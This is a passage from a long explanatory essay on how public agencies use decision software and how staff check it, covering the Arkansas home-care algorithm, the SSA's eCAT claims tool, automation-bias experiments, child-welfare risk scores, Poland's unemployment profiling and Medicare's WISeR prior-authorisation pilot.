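Arkansas pays for carers in people's homes through Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, until 2013 a nurse visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of help the person would get. From 2013 the nurse asked more than 280 questions but still set the hours. In 2016 the state handed that decision to a set of algorithms called Resource Utilization Groups. The nurse still asked the questions, but the algorithms used the answers to sort each person into one of 23 groups, which determined the hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says the federal government had approved its new home-care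 programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been receiving eight hours of help a day through an Arkansas state programme. In 2016 an assessor typed her answers into a laptop and told her that she would now get about four. When she protested, the assessor said, "Sorry, that's what the computer is showing me", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Tech Policy Press reports that nearly half of the people on the programme lost hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), which reached the Arkansas Supreme Court, the plaintiffs alleged an average cut of 43%.

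Dobbs's assessor could report a result but not the reason for it. It is less certain whether senior officials understood more. *Automating Medical Mayhem* (Feldstein, 2018) reports that even the officials who introduced the algorithm could not easily explain the cuts, but its source for this is a magazine article.

The evidence about the errors is firmer. During the litigation, The Markup (2020) reports, the beneficiaries' advocates discovered that the company implementing the tool had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy. The mistake lowered the hours of hundreds of people. (Dobbs's diagnosis alone does not prove that it caused her cut.)

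Few of the people involved were well placed to catch the mistake. The state had chosen the method, and the vendor had turned it into software. The nurses met people with diabetes every week, but they no longer set hours themselves, so they had no figures of their own to compare with the computer's. Anyone who lost hours could appeal, but as Tech Policy Press points out, a successful appeal leaves the algorithm unchanged, so the next person with the same condition gets the same result. A single successful appeal can also look like an exception. Legal Aid of Arkansas had a better chance of seeing a pattern because it represented seven people at once.

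In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm to allocate hours until it had properly adopted rules. He based the ruling on the department's failure to give the public adequate notice, not on these errors. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Care-hours algorithm favored* (2018) reported that a legislative subcommittee cleared the way for the tool's return three days later. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, a federal official also told the state that it could not let nurses set the hours instead, because the government would not approve a "subjective methodology". The errors therefore came to light as a by-product of a dispute about public notice, and might otherwise have gone on reducing people's care.

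### A rule inside a claims tool

Sometimes the people who run a system change it deliberately, and the staff who use it learn of the change only when the screen no longer allows something. State offices that decide disability claims for the US Social Security Administration (SSA) use a program called the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011), the program takes an examiner through the five steps of the disability test and chooses the next questions based on the answers so far. It then produces a written explanation of the decision, which judges may read if the claimant appeals. The office found that every site except Texas had eCAT by May 2011.

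The last of the five steps is to decide whether a person who cannot do their old job could do other work. The Social Security Administration (SSA) has tables of rules for this, based on strength, age, education and work experience. SSA's *Using the Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024) explains that when a claimant fits a rule exactly, the rule "directs" the decision, meaning it settles it. Otherwise the rule is a "framework" that guides the examiner, who still has to decide.

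Rule 204.00 applies to people whose limitations don't involve strength, such as mental illness or poor sight, and serves only as a framework. The Social Security Administration's *Using Rule 204.00 as a Framework for a Determination* (2024) gives two examples in which examiners reach opposite results under the rule. They find a 35-year-old former dishwasher disabled because he or she needed constant prompting and had punched a colleague. A 30-year-old shop clerk who is too anxious to deal with the public is not considered disabled, because enough unskilled jobs remain.

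Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, reports that SSA changed eCAT in connection with version 9.0 so that examiners could no longer use Rule 204.00 to direct a decision by mistake. The regulation stayed the same. Talbert argues that an agency can make policy in this way through mandatory software, without the public notice that American law usually requires for binding rules. He adds that a court would have no reason to ask about the change, since reasoning that examiners cannot enter in the program never reaches the file.

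Talbert's argument is stronger than this example. Under the Social Security Administration's manual, examiners may not use Rule 204.00 to direct a decision, so the update appears to have enforced a written policy rather than created a new one. Talbert concedes that his other example is stronger. In that case, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment software could make, and one study estimated that this cut releases by half.

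Still, eCAT shows how staff can come to learn the rules from a program. Users at the seven sites the inspectors visited praised it as a training tool that made it hard to miss a step. In September 2010, 17.6% of examiners in the state offices were trainees. Someone who learned the job on eCAT would later encounter the restriction on Rule 204.00 as a limit of the program, and would have to open the manual to learn the reason for it.

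The inspectors also found that a file can misrepresent how a decision was made. In one agency, SSA's eCAT team had trained only one of four offices. In the others, most examiners decided the claim first and then filled in eCAT to match. The explanations did not always include all the reasons for the decision, and a judge reading one would have seen a sequence of steps the examiner had not followed.

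Written instructions can also fall behind the software. In June 2019 the Social Security Administration (SSA) was replacing 52 state systems with a single new one, but its manual still required examiners to record certain facts in particular parts of eCAT. SSA's *Recording Information using the Disability Case Processing System (DCPS)* told staff that they could record these facts in the new system and that the agency would update the manual over time. SSA had noticed the mismatch and announced it, which Seattle had failed to do in 1999.

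### How the knowledge gets scattered

The official who decides how to allocate care hours rarely writes the software. The programmer who writes it may never meet a claimant, and the nurse who meets claimants every day doesn't see the code. Each can be good at their job, but finding the Arkansas error required someone to connect how diabetes affects a person's need for help with how the software treated the diagnosis. The state had bought its knowledge of the software from a vendor and had stopped asking its nurses how diabetes affected the help people needed.

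Knowledge also gets lost as people pass it on. Two board members in Seattle understood deferred acceptance in 1999. For parents to benefit, the explanation had to pass from them to the rest of the board, then to administrators, principals and families. The 2001 deposition suggests that it was already distorted within the board. Staff turnover presumably makes this worse, although none of these cases shows how much. When experienced people leave, their successors learn from colleagues, the manual or the software, which may contradict each other. If nobody writes down an update, only the people who made it know that the old advice is wrong.

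Staff can seldom tell from ordinary results that a system is applying different rules from the ones they expect. Seattle's program produced a valid assignment every year, whatever the principals believed about it. A letter cutting someone's care to four hours a day looks the same whether a policy or a programming mistake caused the cut. The untested change to the UK liver software in 2019 was easier to spot because it altered the number of candidates, which staff could compare with earlier figures.

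### Perrow's interactive complexity

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book mainly about hazardous systems such as nuclear power plants, the sociologist Charles Perrow offered a well-known theory of why organisations fail to understand their own technology. He called a system interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see or quickly grasp. Small faults, each harmless on its own, can then combine into an unexpected failure. The danger is greatest when the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another so quickly that operators have little chance to intervene.

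The liver score is a good example of interactive complexity, because its fault appeared only when a patient moved from one formula to the other.

Perrow's idea fits the Arkansas case less well. The tool was complicated, with more than 280 questions and 23 groups, but mishandling a diagnosis sounds like an ordinary mistake in one part of it. The mistake survived because nurses deferred to the computer and appeals corrected one case at a time, so Perrow's idea may describe how people and procedures interacted around the software better than it describes the code.

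In Seattle, deferred acceptance ran as its sponsors intended. Families cannot see some of its interactions, such as Farah's rejection at Hill causing Hana to lose her place at Lake, but the whole procedure can be explained in a paragraph. The change to eCAT also worked as SSA intended.

Tight coupling explains even less, because these officials had time to find out what their systems did. A school district has months between rounds of assignments, and a state can restore somebody's care hours while it investigates a complaint. Simpler systems would be the remedy for interactive complexity, but Seattle's system was already simple. A page of accurate instructions, checked by the programmer and sent to every principal, would probably have been enough there.

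### What software preserves

Software has one large advantage over unwritten practice, which is that people can read it. Seattle's officials contradicted one another about the assignment rule, and one parent found the answer in the code. Nobody could have checked the Arkansas nurses who set care hours before 2016 in the same way. If they had routinely underestimated what people with diabetes needed, Legal Aid would have had to infer the bias from many individual decisions, and correcting it would have meant retraining every nurse. An error in shared software hurts everyone it applies to, but a single correction can fix it for all of them.

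That advantage depends on access and skill. MacGregor was a software engineer and still needed three weeks to get permission, and it took a lawsuit to uncover the Arkansas errors. The advantage also depends on keeping old versions of the code. MacGregor could learn from the program how Seattle assigned pupils in 2007, but a family challenging a decision from 2000 would have needed the code from that year or a reliable record of every change since.

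Even the right version of the code may not reveal what it was meant to do. Someone reading the Arkansas software could see how it handled diabetes, but might not be able to tell whether that was the vendor's mistake or a deliberate choice to save money. To find out, they would need the policy the vendor was supposed to follow, written before anyone complained.

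## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

Arkansas took the decision about care hours away from its nurses. Many agencies instead leave a person in charge who can open the file and depart from the software's recommendation, and they cite that person as the safeguard against software errors. The safeguard works only if the person checks. Psychologists have studied why people with accurate instruments stop checking them, often by having volunteers fly simulated aircraft. Other researchers have asked whether stopping is always a mistake.

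Suppose the housing office buys software that reads each application and alerts an officer to anything wrong. Eve's form lists one child, although other papers in her file show two. The software gives no alert, and the officer approves the form without opening the file. Psychologists call this form of automation bias an omission error. The other form, a commission error, occurs if the software reports that Eve has no medical certificate and the officer removes her eight points, although the certificate is in the file. In that case, the officer has an alert she could compare with the file, whereas to avoid the omission error she would have had to check the file without any prompt.

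### An aid that failed twelve times in a hundred

The psychologist Linda Skitka, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, measured both errors in one experiment. In *Automation*, Skitka reports that 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. These events occurred 100 times in all.

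Half the students had an aid that alerted them to these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always accurate. The aid gave no alert for six events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
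| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" comes from subtracting the other figures from the total.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

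The students with the aid did better overall, because it helped them with many routine events and hurt them on a few unusual ones. Aviation Today (2000) wrote that the gap on the unusual events should set off "alarm bells" about modern cockpit design. Whether such an aid is worth using depends on what the unusual events are. They were scattered at random in the simulator, but in an allocation system they may all concern the same kind of person, as the mishandled diagnoses in Arkansas did.

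The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%. They similarly underestimated how often its instructions were right. So warning people that software makes mistakes may do little good, since these students already believed it did and relied on the aid anyway.

Students' beliefs about the aid's purpose seem to have mattered more. Those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. Students made fewer errors if they thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often. These correlations come from 39 people who answered the questions afterwards, so they don't establish what caused what.

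### Where the attention goes

An earlier experiment had suggested that people stop checking an automated system when they have other things to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

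After about 20 minutes, participants using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those using one whose reliability changed. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so steady performance may make people less watchful even when it is bad. When participants only had to monitor the routine, they caught failures very efficiently, and its reliability made no difference.

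Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey built on such results in a 2010 review that explains both complacency and automation bias as effects of how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks cannot attend to all of them. If automation handles one task without trouble, she learns that checking the raw evidence behind it rarely changes anything, so she checks less often and attends to the tasks that will go wrong without her. After each hour without a problem, her choice seems right. When the automation fails, she may not be looking at the evidence, or she may look without taking it in and follow bad advice with the correct figure on the screen in front of her.

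A caseworker with a queue, a ringing phone and a deadline is in much the same position as the participants who had to steer. The account also predicts that an official with no other duties would check better. But the sessions in the 1993 experiment lasted only half an hour, so they give little idea of how well anyone checks software all day.

One result in Skitka's report fits the account less well. If the students with the aid had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have steered better than the others. They steered no better and found the exercise just as difficult. Perhaps the steering score was too crude to show the benefit, or some of the attention people withdraw from a reliable system may go to nothing useful.

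Agencies often respond to this problem by adding a second reviewer or an instruction to verify. Skitka tested both on another 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems. Pairs missed as many events as single students and followed as much wrong advice. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce either error, and neither did printing "Verify" beside each one. The printed reminder appeared with correct and incorrect instructions alike, so students could not use it to tell which ones were worth checking.

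Students who were given an explanation of the two errors and how they arise followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. The explanation made no difference to the number of events they missed. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the wider literature that neither practice nor instruction prevents these errors, and that experts make them too. The students' improvement is a partial exception, though they still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

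### Recruiters with a better tool

The cockpit experiments used an aid that called out simple events. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua studied a task closer to allocation, in which professionals judged applicants with the help of a prediction. He hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter decided which of 44 applicants to interview for a software job, based only on the applicants' likely ability in mathematics. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew each applicant's actual ability.

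He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without a tool or with one that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications and received feedback. After he excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, 5,184 judgements remained. In the table, the figure for each tool is the average for recruiters without one plus the tool's estimated effect. The score out of ten also reflects how confident the recruiters were in their decisions.

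| Tool | Seconds per application | Correct decisions | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% accurate | 30.2 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% accurate | 18.8 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Over 99% accurate | 18.8 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool, a difference far too large to be chance. The evidence that their accuracy differed is much weaker. The one-point gap in the percentage of correct decisions could easily be chance (p=0.52), and the gap in the score out of ten is borderline (p=0.06). The two groups clicked on about the same number of items in each application.

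In Dell'Acqua's results, recruiters with the 85% tool did not spend significantly less time than those with no tool, so it is more accurate to say that the weaker tool made people slow down than that the better one made them careless. Recruiters with the better tool also made slightly better decisions than those with no tool, though the difference was not significant. A popular version of the result, from a book by Ethan Mollick quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), wrongly says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI at all.

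The recruiters with the 85% tool were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They departed from the tool in about a quarter of cases, and on balance this made their decisions worse. Dell'Acqua argues that following the better tool more often lowered performance, but his estimate of this effect is only weakly significant for the ten-point score and indistinguishable from zero for correct decisions. The raw percentages suggest instead that people can overrule a tool too often even when they read too little about each case.

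The 75% tool mostly helped recruiters who described themselves as experienced. The nearly perfect tool helped these recruiters less than it helped others, because they were more willing to disagree with it. The 75% and 85% tools were prediction models that engineers had written for an earlier experiment, while the nearly perfect tool just reported the applicants' measured ability. Assistants that write out persuasive reasons for their advice might lead people to check more or less than these tools did.

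### When not checking is the right choice

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone who watches several instruments has to look away from each one most of the time, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. Before calling her complacent, a researcher has to work out how often she should look at each instrument and show that she looks less often than that.

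For a caseworker who can either check a recommendation or accept it, a simple rule gives the answer. She should check only if

error rate × chance of catching an error × loss from an error > cost of checking.

Suppose a wrong decision does 1,000 pounds of harm, a check catches 80% of errors, and each check costs 20 pounds of staff time. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, a check prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 40 pounds of harm, twice its cost. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, a check prevents an average of only 8 pounds of harm and isn't worth making. A check breaks even at an error rate of 2.5%.

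| Per 1,000 cases | 5% errors | 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 10 |
| Errors caught if staff check everything | 40 | 8 |
| Harm prevented | £40,000 | £8,000 |
| Cost of checking | £20,000 | £20,000 |

By this rule, an office acts sensibly if it stops checking when the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, even though eight people in every thousand then suffer a mistake that a check would have caught. Calling its staff complacent would be unfair. Someone can still object that a person's home care should not depend on such a calculation, but that is an objection to the policy, not to the staff's attentiveness.

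The rule also needs a correction because, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters show, a check can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose that, at a 5% error rate, the caseworker also overturns 2% of the correct recommendations, and that each of these mistakes does the same harm as a wrong recommendation. They cost 0.95 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 19 pounds a case, which reduces the benefit of checking from 40 to 21 pounds, barely more than its cost. If she overturns 3%, the benefit falls to 11.50 pounds, which is less than the cost, so she should not check.

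A caseworker who looks only at the average error rate can miss the cases that most need checking. Suppose one applicant in ten has diabetes, and the software gets 8% of those cases wrong but only 0.2% of the others. Checking an applicant with diabetes then prevents 64 pounds of harm on average, while checking anyone else prevents less than 2. A caseworker who applies the rule to each group separately will therefore check only the applicants with diabetes, but one who applies it to the overall error rate of about 1% seems to have no reason to check anyone. It is a mistake to check nobody because "the system is 99% right", and also a mistake to check everybody.

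She also has to know the error rate, and small error rates are hard to judge from experience. At a rate of 3%, checking is still worthwhile, since a check costs 20 pounds and prevents 24 pounds of harm on average. Yet a caseworker who catches four errors in five has about a 9% chance of finding nothing wrong in her first 100 checks. She could then reasonably decide that the software is safe and stop checking. After that she would have no way to discover her mistake, or to notice if an update raised the error rate to 10%. Checking also lets the office test whether its belief about the software is still true, a benefit that the simple rule leaves out.

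Some evidence suggests that people do monitor reliable automation less well than they should, even by Moray and Inagaki's standard. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and assigns a penalty to departures from it. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When applied to data from earlier experiments, the model gave higher penalties to the monitoring of people with constant, highly reliable automation, at least for part of the time.

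That result is compatible with the checking rule, in which a lower error rate justifies fewer checks, because the right amount of checking also depends on how much a miss matters. In Skitka's simulator, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds in the red zone. Anyone determined to catch every event had to look at least once every ten seconds, however often the aid failed. Someone willing to miss a few could look less often, and could reasonably cut back further as the aid improved. Her students took part for course credit, and missing a gauge had no obvious consequence for them, so the experiment cannot establish how often they should have looked. It does show that students with an aid looked less, or took in less, than those without one.

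### Who pays for an unchecked mistake

The arithmetic so far has treated all the costs and benefits as if they fell on one person. In a public office, the applicant suffers most of the harm from an error, while the supervisor spends the time needed to prevent it. Suppose that the error rate is 5% and that a wrong decision causes the supervisor only 100 pounds' worth of trouble, through complaints or a reprimand. A check then saves her 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 pounds' worth of trouble but takes 20 pounds' worth of effort. She won't check, although applicants would gain 40 pounds from each check. She would start only if the software were wrong in more than a quarter of cases, and if nobody ever traced errors back to her, she wouldn't check at any error rate.

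Her employer could change the result by giving her a greater stake in avoiding errors. At a 5% error rate, a mistake would have to hurt her more than half as much as it hurts the applicant before checking was worth her effort. Her employer could also make checking easier by setting aside time for it instead of counting only the number of cases she closes. Blame can discourage checking too. If she has to justify every override to a manager but never has to justify agreeing with the computer, checking becomes more of a burden and she has less to lose by accepting a wrong recommendation. How often caseworkers depart from a score therefore reflects their workload and exposure to blame as well as their opinion of the software.

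A supervisor may care about getting every decision right and still serve applicants worse when her software improves. Dell’Acqua proves this with a small model. A worker must accept or reject a candidate, and a tool gives her a score s between 0 and 1. If the candidate is suitable, scores follow the density a·s^(a−1), which favours high values. If not, they follow a·(1−s)^(a−1), which favours low ones. A higher a means a more precise tool, and at a = 1 the score carries no information. When half of all candidates are suitable, Bayes' rule gives the chance that this one is:

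s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)].

The worker can go by this probability, or investigate at a cost C and learn the truth. A correct decision is worth 1 to her, so she investigates only when the probability lies between C and 1−C, where the risk of a mistake is greater than C. The table shows this for C = 0.2.

| Accuracy of the tool alone | Cases the worker investigates | Final decisions that are wrong | Worker's average payoff |
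|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90% | 1.4% | 0.81 |
| 75% | 60% | 4.0% | 0.84 |
| 87.5% | 26% | 3.7% | 0.91 |
| 97% | 6% | 1.2% | 0.98 |

When the tool's accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, the share of wrong decisions nearly triples, because the worker investigates far fewer cases. Checking less is a reasonable choice for her. Each improvement raises her payoff, since she values the effort she saves more than she minds the extra mistakes. The candidates save no effort and face more mistakes. They do better than they did with the poor tool only when it becomes very accurate.

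The model assumes that an investigation always reveals the truth, so it exaggerates the benefit of human effort. Dell'Acqua notes that with fallible investigators, a very good tool would lead to better decisions than a useless one. He also finds that workers who underestimate the tool make better decisions because they investigate more, but this result depends on the same assumption. It can fail in practice, as it did with the recruiters he studied, who often overruled the 85% tool and were wrong more often than it was.

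The model and the checking rule also assume that a person's ability to catch errors stays constant. A caseworker who has stopped opening files may become worse at spotting mistakes, which makes checking less useful and gives her another reason not to check.

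## What do caseworkers do with the scores they are given?

Child welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, made up their minds about a case before they looked at the computer's risk score, and they hardly ever changed them afterwards. Students in a flight simulator, by contrast, followed most of the wrong instructions their automated aid gave them. Officials elsewhere have given scores like Douglas County's more weight, or have quietly worked around them. How officials use a score depends a lot on what else they know about the case and how much trouble disagreeing would cause them.

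### Deciding before looking

Evidence from Douglas County is unusually direct because the county filmed its staff at work. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of meetings in which teams decided whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. The 41 usable recordings cover 207 reports and come from a randomised trial in which only some teams could see the score.

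The software uses 460 facts from past child welfare and benefits records to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. It converts the prediction into a score from 1 to 20. At the time, children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those who scored 20 had a 35% chance. The calculation uses nothing from the new report, so an injury described there cannot raise the score.

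A team first read the family's history and the new report, then discussed the case, and only then opened the score. The whole review took about 12 minutes on average. If the score supported the team's decision, someone remarked on it and they moved on. Nobody in the transcripts questioned such a score. Middling scores meant little to the workers, one of whom called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, which could have helped a team choose a cutoff, but the workers talked only about the score itself.

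When a high score contradicted a decision to close a case, the team usually looked for a fault in the software. Workers said it gave too much weight to old history or to alcohol, or did not account for a social worker who was already visiting the family. Some of these objections were sound. In one case with a score of 19, the team pointed out that the county had already investigated the earlier concerns. Other objections were guesses by workers who were well placed to judge the family but knew little about how the software scored it. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials. Some assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although the software did not use criminal records.

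Only two scores, a 16 and a 20, changed a decision. Both times, the team had planned to close the report but decided to look further. The score of 20 was for a report alleging sexual abuse. The team had seen no need for a new case because the child already had an open one, but after seeing the score they alerted the colleagues handling that case.

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether reports with higher scores were more likely to lead to an investigation, and found no significant association (a coefficient of −0.02 per point, with a standard error of 0.04). But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a strong association, since the odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 3 times the odds at a score of 1. Even a strong association would not have proved that the scores influenced decisions, because a team that reads the same history the software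 uses will often agree with it anyway. The conversations are better evidence, although the tool was new and the workers knew that researchers would study the recordings.

### When selective use works

Ignoring most scores can be sensible if the middle ones carry little information. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, evaluated a score that supervisors in Northampton County received with the usual case records. Their randomised study covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

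So the score changed decisions in Northampton County, mainly for children scored as most at risk. It had more effect there than in Douglas County, possibly because supervisors saw it before deciding. The fall in later reports is encouraging, but it doesn't show that every placement was justified, and it may be partly because children in foster care no longer lived in the home that had prompted the first report.

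In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a score for the staff who screen calls about possible maltreatment. The score runs from 1 to 20, and the highest scores trigger a default recommendation to investigate. A screener who wants to close such a case needs a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that a technical fault had miscalculated some of the inputs, so screeners had seen wrong scores in some cases.

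In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova treated the fault as a natural experiment, comparing the scores screeners saw with those the model should have produced. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed approval to override it. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, and could apparently tell that some scores did not fit.

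This is among the best evidence that people can catch software errors in ordinary work. But a "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the model would have produced with correct inputs, and many of the differences were small. A correctly calculated score can still be a bad guide to whether a child is safe, and we can't tell from this fault whether screeners notice when it is.

Screeners also differ in how they use the score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. The senior workers were also far more likely to order an investigation, even after the researchers controlled for the score and other case features. The less experienced workers may have relied on the score because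 they had no settled standard of their own. The comparison can't show which group made better decisions, since the senior workers' tendency to investigate may reflect good judgment or excessive caution.

### Poland's three profiles

Polish job centres used an algorithm with more direct consequences. From 2014 to 2019, they had to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* reports that supporters presented the algorithm as a way to standardise assessments across the country and spend money more rationally. Before it was introduced, staff had tended to favour better-skilled applicants, who were easier to place in work.

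About a third of unemployed people received the profile for those who supposedly lacked "employment potential". *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that this formally excluded them from most programmes for helping people find jobs. Staff could change a profile, but Jędrzej Niklas, a researcher in law and technology, found that the rules made this difficult. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the law gave unemployed people no right to learn how the computer had assessed them, to challenge the result or to demand that a person intervene. A clerk who accepted a wrong profile would therefore seldom hear about the mistake.

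Clerks still had room for judgement earlier, when they entered the answers from which the computer worked out the profile, and *Changing social citizenship* found that they used considerable discretion in doing so. A clerk might believe that a man would benefit from a training course but see that his answers will put him in the excluded third. Changing the profile afterwards would mean challenging the rules, but she can quickly record an ambiguous answer about his willingness to work in the most favourable way. The computer then produces the profile she wanted, and the file shows no disagreement. Applicants also had reasons to shape their answers, and Niklas reports that some tried to game the system.

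Staff in American child protection have done something similar. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes research in which some workers in one state manipulated their risk assessment tool. Workers there also escalated cases that they would probably not have considered risky on their own judgement. The researcher, Feely, blames the tool's design more than the workers, because nobody had specified how to combine "a hard number" with clinical judgement and each agency had to work it out alone.

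Polish clerks had reason to resist the profiles more than the rules allowed. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. Its data were unreliable, and its designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis. Clerks could not easily have discovered any of this, since the government never published how the tool worked. A clerk might have noticed that a particular profile made no sense for the person it described, but could not have known that the whole scale was flawed.

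### Does a computer's advice carry special weight?

In field studies it is hard to know whether officials follow a recommendation because it comes from a computer or because they find it convincing. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc separated these two reasons in three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a hypothetical decision using a prediction and other information that contradicted it. The researchers attributed the same prediction to either an algorithm or a human expert.

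In all the experiments, participants followed the algorithm no more often than the expert. If they deferred automatically to computers, they would have followed it more often. The second experiment also tested selective adherence, a tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. Participants followed such advice more readily, whether it came from a computer or a human. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suspect that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm in dealing with childcare benefits, had made them more alert.

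These results show that labelling advice as algorithmic did not make it more influential, but they do not show that people resisted bad advice. The participants also lacked the conditions under which the attentional account predicts complacency, namely a queue of cases and months of seeing the same software be right. Selective adherence is the more worrying possibility for a public service, because officials who practise it will look independent. If they override the software's harsh recommendations for one group and accept them for another, the records will show a reasonable number of overrides, but the second group will still suffer.

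### Medicare pays companies from the savings

In the cases so far, the person reviewing the software had no financial interest in the result. By contrast, Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for older people, has a program that pays the companies that review treatment requests a share of what Medicare saves. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) launched the program, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and plans to run it until the end of 2031.

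CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the programme covers a narrow set of services with a history of fraud, waste or inappropriate use, such as skin substitutes, electrical nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee osteoarthritis. Emergency and inpatient-only services are exempt. CMS has reason to look at some of these bills, because average spending on each skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to figures from the health research organisation KFF cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

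A doctor can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. A technology company in each state compares the paperwork with Medicare's existing coverage rules. Software can approve a request without human involvement, and CMS wants it to do so wherever possible. A clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial, which protects patients from fully automated refusals as long as the clinician really examines the case.

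Critics doubt that the clinician will disagree with the software. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports their argument that reviewers with heavy workloads frequently defer to it, and that doctors can't tell how the companies' proprietary tools assess a request. The companies also have a financial reason not to encourage disagreement. According to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Medicare pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews but pays the companies in the WISeR pilot a share of "averted expenses". A company therefore earns less when a clinician overturns a proposed denial.

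Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* puts the share at up to 20%. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the programme, puts it at up to 25% in *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*. The newsletter also reports that CMS's actuary warned that companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

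CMS answers that it audits decisions, cuts the pay of inaccurate companies and can expel the worst. Companies must process unlimited resubmissions at their own expense, can earn only one payment per patient, and lose that payment if the patient or doctor wins an appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for the programme's records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the first release, which ran to about 1,000 pages. EFF found in those documents that a low quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5 to 10%.

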